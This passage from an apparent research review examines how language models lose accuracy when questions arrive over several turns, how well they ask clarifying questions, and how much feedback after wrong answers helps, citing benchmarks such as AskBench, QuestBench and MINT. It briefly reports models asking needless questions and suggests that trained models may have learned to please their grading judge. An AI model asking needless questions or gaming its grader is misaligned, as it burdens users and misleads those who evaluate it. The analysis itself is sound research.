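Laban and his team later repeated their test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. According to the article, the new loss was measured against giving the model the pieces in a single message. If so, the original loss measured the same way would be roughly 36%, so part of the improvement comes from using a lower baseline.

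Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent replication in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They adapted 414 of Laban and Hayashi's questions and ran them on eight models, several released in 2026. The average score fell from 91.7% when the question was complete to 55.4% when it came in pieces, a relative drop of 40%. The table compares four of the newer models with two from the 2025 study. Each cell gives the score for the complete question, then the score for the pieces.

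| Model | Mathematics | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025 study) | 92 → 71 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 study) | 90 → 64 | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

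The loss has almost disappeared in code, perhaps because developers now train models heavily for long programming sessions, but it has not shrunk in mathematics. The four newer models solve the school problems almost perfectly in one turn, yet they lost 29 points on average when the question came in pieces, compared with 27 for the fifteen models of 2025. The scoring was stricter this time, because Chen and colleagues counted only the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi gave credit for the best answer at any turn. That difference could hide some progress in mathematics, but a large improvement would still show.

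The database results call for more caution because five of the eight models scored between 42.0% and 43.0% when questions arrived in pieces, although they come from different companies and differ in size. Scores this close suggest that the questions or the scoring partly limited the results.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users discuss a requirement or change their minds. In their example, a user who is buying four bags suggests two instead, then either drops the idea or confirms it. A rejected suggestion should change nothing, but it lowered the average by a further 8.1 points, while an accepted one lowered it by 5.6. Even two harmless questions about the requirement lowered it by 4.4. The gains in code were also fragile. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68% after the harmless questions, and to 44% when the user changed a requirement, which in the coding tasks was the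 function's name. Real users often do these things, so a model that handles plain sharded questions well may still do badly with them.

*TurnWise* (2026) compares chat models' multi-turn replies with their own single-turn replies, without splitting the questions, and finds that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* splits 750 questions that require a model to search for documents and combine facts from several of them. Models again became much less reliable. With some search methods, though, repeating the earlier information nearly erased the gap, a better result than Laban and Hayashi got from repetition.

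### Training models to wait

Since models can already solve these questions in one turn, they may be able to learn from their own single-turn answers. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) this way. They first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant holds off answering or asks for the missing fact until it has everything it needs. The models learned not to guess, but then too often held off even when they had all the facts.

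The next step corrects this by running the same model in two roles. The teacher gets all the pieces in one message. The student gets them over several turns and writes its own replies along the way. At each word of the final answer, the method compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to every possible next word. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the training reduces

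½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum is zero when the two agree. Only the student changes, so it gradually learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered the complete question.

After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-turn score on sharded mathematics problems, which closed 75% to 100% of the gap. They did about as well as before on complete questions, and their conversations used up to 33% fewer tokens. Instructing a model to wait, or having a judge model block early answers, helped far less. These results contradict the claim by Liu and colleagues that better training alone can't close the gap, at least for questions whose facts all arrive eventually.

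The training problems came from GSM8K and were sharded in the same way as the test problems, so the models had practiced this exact format. They recovered most of the loss on database queries and actions only after some further training. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* extends the method to users who revise their requests, by always giving the teacher the user's final version of the task. This raised the average score of four models by 10.8 points across mathematics, code, database queries and actions.

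## Clarifying questions: noticing what is missing and asking for it

In tests of clarifying questions, the model gets the missing fact only if it asks for it, whereas when a user reveals one fact per message, the model eventually gets everything it needs without having to ask.

### Four abilities in one score

*Knowing When Not to Answer*, a 2026 paper on detecting incomplete requests, uses a problem in which Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each. She sells 54 muffins and raises $108. If the user leaves out the price, a model may fail to notice, assume $1 and answer $54. It may notice that something is missing but ask how many muffins fit on a tray, which the user has already said. It may ask for the price, learn that it is $2, and then forget the donation and answer $144. Even if the user gives the price, the model may ask whether every muffin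 costs the same.

The same failures occur with ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the film. A model can name the 2014 actress without mentioning the others, or ask an irrelevant question about the plot. Even after the user specifies the 1999 version, it can name the 1982 actress or ask which version the user means.

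A model needs to notice when something is missing, ask for the right item, use the reply, and not ask when nothing is missing. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the first three a model failed at, and it doesn't reveal unnecessary questions if the final answer is right.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a small Qwen model worked on the muffin problem with a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely it is that information is missing. Whenever the estimate reached 50%, the system told the model to ask. The model asked two useful questions, but then the estimate fell to 35% before the user had mentioned the donation, and the model answered $144. It corrected this to $108 when the user mentioned the donation. Across the models tested, the probe had failed to detect the missing information in 68% to 100% of premature answers, so detection failed more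 often than the instruction to ask.

### Choosing the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates the second ability by removing one needed fact from a problem and giving the model a list of possible questions. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. As an equation, this is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or say that it needs no question. Only x₀ is both unknown and sufficient to determine y.

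Such a problem is called underspecified because it has one clear meaning but can't be solved without more information. The question about Annie is ambiguous because it has several meanings, each with an answer. Underspecified problems are easier to score because a program can work out which questions would help.

The mathematics problems come from a variant of GSM8K and appear either in words or as equations. The benchmark also has logic puzzles about the traits of an imaginary person and planning problems about stacking blocks. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each model chose a correct question when the prompt had no examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

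| Model | Math in words | Math as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3 | 98.0 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7 | 96.7 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 94.7 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 96.7 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

A simple search program scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on planning. GPT-4o chose the right question for the logic puzzles only 27.4% of the time, although it could solve at least one version of every puzzle with the missing fact restored, so the models' trouble with logic didn't come from an inability to solve the puzzles.

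A model that can choose the right question from a list may still fail to notice that it needs to ask one. Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and let models reply "not sure". A fact was missing from 41.8% of the planning problems, but GPT-4o said "not sure" in only 0.7% of cases. On the equations, it almost always chose the right question, but its F1 score for identifying incomplete problems was 30, compared with 43 for random labels. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 84.

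In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to several missing facts and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The equations had become so easy that they had to write a harder version. The logic puzzles were still difficult. Models almost never said that an incomplete puzzle was complete, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model found the exact smallest set of facts it needed in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three.

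Huang and colleagues also measure final sufficiency, which is whether the information a model has collected determines the answer, regardless of what the model answers. Suppose an animal can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model learns only that it has no gills and then answers "penguin", it may be right, but only by luck. This distinction can matter a lot on MediQ, a medical benchmark where a mid-sized model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone.

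A bad first question does little harm if the model keeps asking. In the logic puzzles, when models asked for a relevant fact only on their second try, 12 of 14 came within 5 points of the final sufficiency they reached after a good first question.

### Getting the fact and using it

*MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) requires models to write their own requests, because a list of options makes asking easier. Each of its 2,310 mathematics problems lacks exactly one fact. GPT-4o-mini is given that fact and reveals it only if the request matches it, so a model must ask for something like "the missing value of a(1)" rather than for general help. Because models are told that they may make requests, the test measures little of their ability to notice that something is missing.

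| Model | Never got the fact | Got it but answered wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 54.0% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini obtained the fact about equally often, so nearly all of the 44-point difference in their accuracy comes from how they used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the fact most often but still answered only half the questions correctly. Some failures in the first column may have occurred because GPT-4o-mini refused a valid request.

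### Ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have labeled clear or ambiguous. Each of the 575 ambiguous ones could be made more specific in 4.3 ways on average. They tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that clarified most often did so in only about 5% of their replies.

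Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it. The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at recognizing ambiguity was just a tendency to say yes. The prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages questions. Still, models asked even fewer questions when the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, although no passage could show which Annie the user meant.

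Newer systems behave similarly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests deep research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on requests with key details missing. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses by whether the agent didn't notice the gap, noticed it and stated an assumption, or asked the user. Every agent most often failed to notice the gap. When they did notice it, they usually made an assumption rather than asking.

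### AskBench: from altered question to final answer

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) tests the whole process in one conversation. Its benchmark, AskBench, takes 100 questions from each of four sources: MATH-500, the medical exam collection MedQA, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and the difficult reasoning tasks in BBH. A language model removes or blurs important details in the questions and lists what it took out. In one example, the original task is to diagnose a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain from his heart tracing. The altered version mentions only a patient with chest pain and a tracing. The model's list includes his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the tracing.

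The tested model sees only the altered question. After each reply, a judge model decides whether the tested model has asked for clarification or given a final answer. If it has asked for clarification, the judge responds as the user and reveals only what was requested. The conversation lasts at most three turns, and the tested model must answer by the third. The judge then compares the final answer with the known answer to the original question.

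AskBench reports accuracy and two measures of questioning. Coverage is the share of final answers that the model gave after obtaining every fact on the list. The needless-question rate is the share of conversations in which the model kept asking after it had all of those facts.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
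| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 93% on the four original benchmarks, and the missing details lowered its score by roughly 36 points. It rarely obtained every listed fact, yet it was right more than half the time, so over 40% of its answers were correct without complete information. Some were probably lucky guesses, since MedQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. In other cases the missing detail may not have mattered, since Zhao and colleagues checked 50 altered questions and found some whose lists included details that didn't decide the answer.

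When the mathematics problems from QuestBench were put through the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained the missing fact before answering in only 33.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 31.6%. Older models had chosen the right question from a list about 90% of the time. The two tests differ in several ways, but a gap this large suggests that models can often identify the right question but don't ask it.

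The trained models in the table learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and receives rewards for good ones. A question that covered every missing item earned 1 point, and one that covered some of them earned 0.8. The penalty was 0.8 points for an irrelevant question and 2 points for answering before the last turn, even if the answer was right. On the last turn, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and another question lost 2.

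On the MATH-500 questions, this raised accuracy from 42.2% to 73.0% and coverage from 34.0% to 83.0%. Training the model to imitate example conversations worked less well, raising overall accuracy only to 42.5% and cutting the model's score on medical conversations by more than half.

The training also made the model ask questions too often, probably because the rewards never favored an immediate answer. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear requests, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the version trained on missing details did so only 62.5% of the time. Judging from the reported fractions, there were probably only eight clear requests, so the estimate is very rough.

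The accuracy gains may also be overstated, because the same judge gave the rewards and graded the test, though two other judges agreed with it on 98% of 50 sampled conversations. On complete MedQA questions, the model trained on missing details improved from 65.3% to 93.6%, and the one trained on false claims reached 99.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.3%. Better questioning can't explain these gains, because nothing is missing from those questions. The models may have learned to give answers the judge scores highly, or the training data may have overlapped with the test.

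The false claims come from the other half of AskBench, where the user gives all the facts but confidently adds a mistake. One user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and the model should correct this before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 84.0% accuracy. Training on such cases raised the small model's accuracy from 44.3% to 54.8%, but it then asked needless questions in 46.3% of conversations.

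### More messages with the same number of tokens

In AskBench, only the user holds missing information. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) have two copies of a model play cooperative games in which each player sees something the other doesn't. Each player has a total of 128 tokens. Games are split into 2, 4, 8 or 16 messages, counting both players, so the longest conversations allow only 16 tokens per message. Silent reasoning before a message doesn't count toward the limit. This tests whether a chance to react to the partner helps when the amount of communication stays the same.

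The effect of more messages depended on the game, although in principle they should never hurt, because a player can split one long message into several short ones.

| Game | What the players must do | Effect of more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Decide whose board comes from earlier in the same game | Gemini models without extra reasoning improve somewhat; GPT-4o, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B stay near 50%, the level of chance |
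| COVR | Answer a question about two images, one seen by each player | Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from 53.2% to 59.3% without extra reasoning, but falls from 61.5% to 58.8% with it; most other changes are small |
| MD3 and tangram | Pick the image that the partner describes | All models get worse |
| Name game | Find the one person who appears in both players' databases | Models improve substantially |

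The improvement in the name game is mostly luck. Models usually proposed one person per message, so more messages gave them more guesses. The repeated-attempt baseline, a program that proposed a random new person each time, improved in much the same way, and with 16 messages it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra reasoning.

In the image games, models stopped too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the 16 messages it was allowed on average in MD3, although the prompt encouraged players to be certain before answering. The newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. Excessive agreement with the partner doesn't seem to be the cause, because in chess, when one Gemini player accepted an answer the other suggested, that answer was right 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro.

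People who played a similar image game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used about 60 tokens between them. They had more images to choose from, but they spoke aloud, had no token limit and knew that one of the images would match.

Under the equal split, a player can't save unused tokens for a message that needs them, which makes the longest conversations awkward. That could explain some of the decline, but not why players left most of their messages unused. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that with the same total number of questions, models working on logic and gene regulation often obtained more of the needed facts when they asked over several turns. In school mathematics, however, a limit of one question per turn often made them stop early and guess.

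### A question or a provisional answer

Asking takes up the user's time, and a guess may be right. A block-building game described in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) scores both choices. It effectively awards 10 points for a correct structure and deducts 10 for a wrong one and 5 for a question. A guess that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking earns 5, assuming the reply guarantees a correct structure. Guessing is therefore better only when p is above 0.75. The system asks when an instruction omits the number of blocks, because its guesses in those cases are right about 65% of the time and would earn 3 points on average.

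*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule that a model should ask a question only if the expected benefit of hearing the reply, compared with acting now, outweighs the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in a similar way.

This changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction in the block game deducts 5 points and always leads to the right structure. A guess then earns 10 points if it is right and 5 if it is wrong, so it is never worse than asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that earlier tests generally miss this because they end the conversation at the first answer. AskBench does the same, so it can't give credit for a provisional answer that the user then corrects.

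Their own system generates several interpretations of the user's request, simulates the user's replies to a question and to an answer, and chooses whichever has the higher expected value. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, the system often estimated that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

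OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, also favors provisional answers. The passage reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025) says that a model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, except when a wrong assumption would be harmful, for example by sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

That advice works only if the user can spot the mistake and the model can recover from it. A user who sees only "$54" can't tell that the model assumed a price of $1, so the model has to state the assumption. But *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that stating assumptions did not guarantee better answers. The sharded conversations showed that a premature answer can keep misleading the model even after the user supplies the missing facts. Asking first therefore seems better whenever a mistake would be hard to notice or undo.

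*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate on long tasks by 15.3 points when the goal is incomplete or ambiguous, but would do little to stop them from violating constraints. Agents may also ask far too many questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), agents turn written engineering briefs into structural designs. Letting them ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings, but they also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting questions to details the agent had marked as assumptions eliminated the needless ones but also lost three correct results.

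Most benchmarks set no explicit penalty for such questions. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, although a blood test asks more of a patient than a question about age. Some questions also get no useful reply, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) classifies questions about software tasks as answerable, unanswerable or redundant. AskBench reports needless questions separately and doesn't subtract them from accuracy. Its two trained models have almost the same accuracy, 61.5% and 61.7%, but the second asks needless questions nearly five times as often. Even a small penalty for each conversation with needless questions would put the first model ahead.

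## Feedback after a wrong answer: how much it adds and who limits the gain

A clarifying question lets the model get a missing fact before it answers. Feedback comes after a wrong answer, when the model usually has all the facts but has made a mistake with them. Most models solve more problems when they get feedback, but they also improve when they simply try again, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the feedback.

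### What explanations added in MINT

Wang and colleagues measured this in 2023 with MINT, which has 586 problems. Of these, 316 are reasoning questions from sources such as GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. The rest are 136 programming tasks and 134 household tasks, in which the model types commands to find and move objects in a simulated home.

MINT tested 20 models with each of its two simulated users. One only responds "Your answer is wrong", and the other gives suggestions written by GPT-4. Both conditions had the same limits on turns and solutions, so the difference in scores shows how much the suggestions add to being told only that the answer is wrong.

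Explanations raised the models' success rates by 1.7 to 17.2 points. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, and Claude 2 from 39.9% to 50.0%. GPT-4, which received its own suggestions, fell from 69.5% to 68.8%.

Much of the improvement came from the household tasks. The median gain across the 20 models was 15.7 points on those tasks but 4.8 on the reasoning questions. The model with the largest overall gain, a small version of Code Llama, improved by 45.5 points on household tasks and 9.2 on reasoning. Claude 2 gained 2.8 points on reasoning. The range of 2 to 17 points therefore overstates what most models gained in mathematics and general knowledge.

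Some models failed for reasons unrelated to the explanations. In every programming task, the chat version of Code Llama 34B marked its programs with a marker from its training instead of following the instructions. GPT-4's suggestions raised the chat version's score on these tasks by 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the base version.

The quality of the explanations also mattered. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the problem solver and changed the model that wrote the feedback.

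| Feedback written by | Its own score compared with GPT-3.5's | Effect of its feedback on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +33.3 | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant | +9.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (long-context version) | +4.1 | −10.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, raw | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, raw | −9.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −18.3 | −14.0 |
| Code Llama 34B, chat | −19.1 | +3.2 |

Bad feedback can evidently be worse than only telling the model that its answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ability to solve problems and the ability to give useful feedback could be independent, and they point to the last row, where feedback from the weakest solver still helped. But the two columns have a correlation of 0.61, mostly because GPT-4 was best at both, and seven models are too few to settle whether the abilities are independent.

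### When more turns change the ranking

Wang and colleagues also found that a model with a worse single-turn score can overtake a better one after several turns, as Claude Instant did with the more expensive Claude 2. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at different turn limits, without GPT-4's explanations.

| Turn limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
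| Claude Instant | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |

In this condition, the models could spend turns running Python programs or acting in the simulated home, and the user told them at most once that they were wrong. The change of order therefore reflects how well they used tools and extra steps, and has little to do with learning from explanations. The change also comes entirely from the household tasks. With five turns, Claude 2 was still slightly ahead on reasoning (52.2% to 50.0%) and programming (36.8% to 35.3%), but it completed only 14.2% of the household tasks, compared with 47.0% for Claude Instant. On a purely mathematical test, the order might well have stayed the same.

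MINT's selection of problems also distorts some of these comparisons. MINT removed problems that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns, which lowered GPT-3.5's own scores most, especially at the shortest turn limits. This partly explains why GPT-3.5 solved only 2.7% of the problems in one turn, compared with 26.4% for Claude 2. The artificially low start probably also contributed to GPT-3.5's improvement per extra turn, which was the steepest of all the models. Comparing the same model with and without explanations is safer because both scores come from the same problems, but those problems are harder than a typical set, so feedback has more room to help.

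*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) found that models changed rank within mathematics. GPT-4o acted as an interviewer that had the solution to each question and commented on wrong answers without revealing the solution. Six models, including another copy of GPT-4o, had three attempts at each of 500 questions adapted from MATH.

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 | Most that three independent attempts could give |
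|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 30.3% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4% | 43.6% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 8.8% | 22.2% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.2% | 23.6% | 34.6% | 22.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B started behind Qwen2.5-Math and finished 7 points ahead of it. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from fourth place to last. Kim and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of the models' scores fell from 0.161 to 0.126. The scores in the table show little narrowing, with a standard deviation of 0.144 after one attempt, 0.147 after two and 0.134 after three.

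The experiment has no condition in which models retry without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the interviewer's comments from that of extra attempts. The last column gives a partial check. Independent retries help most when a model has the same chance of solving every problem, in which case three attempts would give an accuracy of 1 − (1 − acc@1)³. Four of the six models finished below this limit, so retries could in principle explain their whole improvement. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Math finished 12 and 11 points above it, so independent retries can't fully explain their gains.

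That help may not have come from correcting the models' mistakes. GPT-4o had first altered the questions to guard against memorization, removing details or replacing numbers with unknowns, so that 1.5 cups of flour in one recipe became y cups. GPT-4o was also instructed to explain the question in its feedback if a model seemed not to understand it. Some comments may therefore have restored what the alteration had removed, which would make them closer to answers to a clarifying question. After one round of feedback, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, almost the same as its 55.3% on the original questions. The feedback was also imperfect. Human reviewers judged 85.8% of 162 sampled messages appropriate.

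### Retries, self-feedback and the best teacher

Cupiał and colleagues ran the missing comparison in June 2026. In their study, a "student" model solves problems and a "teacher" model comments on its attempts. Thirteen models with 1 to 120 billion parameters took both roles, which gave 169 pairs. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the study does not cover the strongest commercial systems.

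The problems came from four benchmarks: Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles with unfamiliar rules to work out) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in colored grids). A student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a verifier ended the conversation after a correct attempt. In the main experiment, the teacher did not have the answer. Its instructions were to find the most important mistake and give the most useful information for the next attempt, without stating the final answer. For programs and grids, the teacher also received the results of automatic checks.

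One grid puzzle shows what good feedback can do. The student, Gemma 4 31B, had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross but mirrored some of them. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, replied that the examples rotate the shape instead, and listed the correct rotation for each arm of the cross. The student solved the puzzle on its next attempt. The teacher had worked out the whole rule, which was most of the problem, and left the student to draw the finished grid.

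Cupiał and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the student saw its previous attempt and an instruction to produce a corrected solution, but no comments. In the second, the student also wrote comments on its own attempt. In the third, the comments came from whichever of the thirteen teachers led to the highest score for that student. The table shows average accuracy after ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in parentheses.

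| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries only | 43.9 (+20.7) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 18.2 (+11.6) |
| Own feedback | 48.6 (+24.7) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 26.9 (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5 (+36.9) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retries alone produced 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher on Omni-MATH, and between 43% and 51% on the other benchmarks. A researcher who tested only the best teachers and credited the whole gain to feedback would have estimated its effect at about twice the true size.

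Self-feedback in mathematics has a modest effect on average, but the effect varies widely between students. Six of the thirteen students did better on Omni-MATH with their own feedback than with plain retries, six did worse, and one did equally well. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. All four Qwen models improved, and both GPT-OSS models got worse.

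The ARC-AGI-1 result contains an error or an unexplained difference between runs. On its first attempt, Gemma 4 31B solved about 10% of the puzzles in the retry condition and 53% in the self-feedback condition, although the two conditions should be identical until the first wrong answer. Without this model, the average advantage of self-feedback over retries shrinks from 8.7 points to about 5.

### Choosing the teacher after seeing the results

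The best-teacher scores may overstate how much feedback helps, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher from the same results they reported. With thirteen teachers to choose from, one will often look good partly by chance, and a user has to choose a teacher before seeing any results.

The average over all teachers avoids this problem. On Omni-MATH it was 52.1%, 8 points above retries, compared with 17 points for the best teachers. But this average underestimates what good feedback can do, because it includes feedback from models as weak as Llama 3.2 1B.

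Chance probably explains only a small part of the best teachers' advantage in mathematics. With 512 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.2 points. If all thirteen teachers were equally good, the best would on average beat the others' mean by about 1.7 standard errors, or less than 4 points. Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, which would also be very unlikely if the teachers were equally good. Choosing it in advance for every student would have produced most of the reported benefit.

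That would have been hard to predict. Gemma 4 26B solved only about 24% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 55%. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers for the same student, the teacher with the lower first-attempt score produced better results in 41% of cases on Omni-MATH and 30% on Codeforces. But first attempts may be a poor measure of Gemma 4 26B's knowledge, since it solved 67% of the Omni-MATH problems after ten attempts with its own feedback.

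### Why most of the gain comes early

Most of the gain from feedback seems to come early. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, the second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, depending on the benchmark, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, where they responded to wrong answers with messages like those a person might write. The models solved most of their MATH problems on the first attempt and few new ones in the rest of the ten turns.

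Such a curve is not evidence that models learn from the feedback, because retries without feedback also produce most of their gain early. A model soon solves the problems it has a good chance of solving. The patchy model from the discussion of scoring, which used no feedback, gained 12 of its 19 points on the second attempt.

Technical problems on the first attempt can add to the effect. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump between the first two attempts may come from formatting. Qwen3.5 27B solved only 12% of the Omni-MATH problems at first but reached 62% through retries alone. A model that can solve most of these problems should score higher than 12% on its first attempt. One possible reason for the low score is the 8,192-token limit on replies, which may have cut off long solutions before the final answer.

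In either case, a user who pays for each attempt gets most of the benefit from the first few rounds. One who has explained the error three or four times without success can expect little from a tenth attempt.

### Whether the student or the teacher limits the gain

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the gain depends more on the student than on the teacher. On Omni-MATH, each student's average gain explained 86% of the variation among the 169 pairs, and each teacher's average explained 9%. Across all four benchmarks, the student's share ranged from 80% to 96% and the teacher's from 1% to 13%.

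These percentages overstate how much students differ in their use of feedback, because the gains include improvement from retries, which doesn't depend on the teacher. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.2 1B gained 7 points from retries and Qwen3.5 27B gained 50, so knowing which model was the student would predict much of the variation even if all feedback were useless. Comparing only the gains beyond those from retries would have been more informative.

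The published scores allow a rough comparison. For the ten students whose best teacher was Gemma 4 26B, the gain beyond retries ranged from less than 1 point for GPT-OSS-120B to 34 points for Qwen3.5 9B. All ten had the same teacher and problems, so students seem to differ greatly in how much they gain from a given teacher. Part of the reason may be that GPT-OSS-120B solved many of the problems without help and had fewer left to improve on. But Gemma 4 31B started lower than GPT-OSS-120B, at 42% compared with 55%, and finished higher, at 73% compared with 70%.

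A small share of the variation can still matter to a user who has only one model. On Omni-MATH, the gap between a student's best and worst teachers averaged 16 points. In MINT, the gap between the best and worst sources of feedback for GPT-3.5 was 29 points.

The setup also lowered students' accuracy, because each student and teacher in the main experiment could see only one earlier round of the conversation. When Cupiał and colleagues showed the four Gemma models five earlier rounds, the average accuracy over all ten attempts rose by 9 points on Omni-MATH and 12 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, most of this improvement came from pairs in which the teacher was the better solver, perhaps because a strong teacher can recognize a mistake that the student keeps making.

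### Correct feedback and persistent errors

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether weak teachers are the only obstacle to improvement by giving the teacher the correct answer. The five models tested as solvers were three Llama models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, the teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts, then explained which step was wrong or how to proceed. A program masked the correct answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver saw all its earlier attempts with the feedback on them and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

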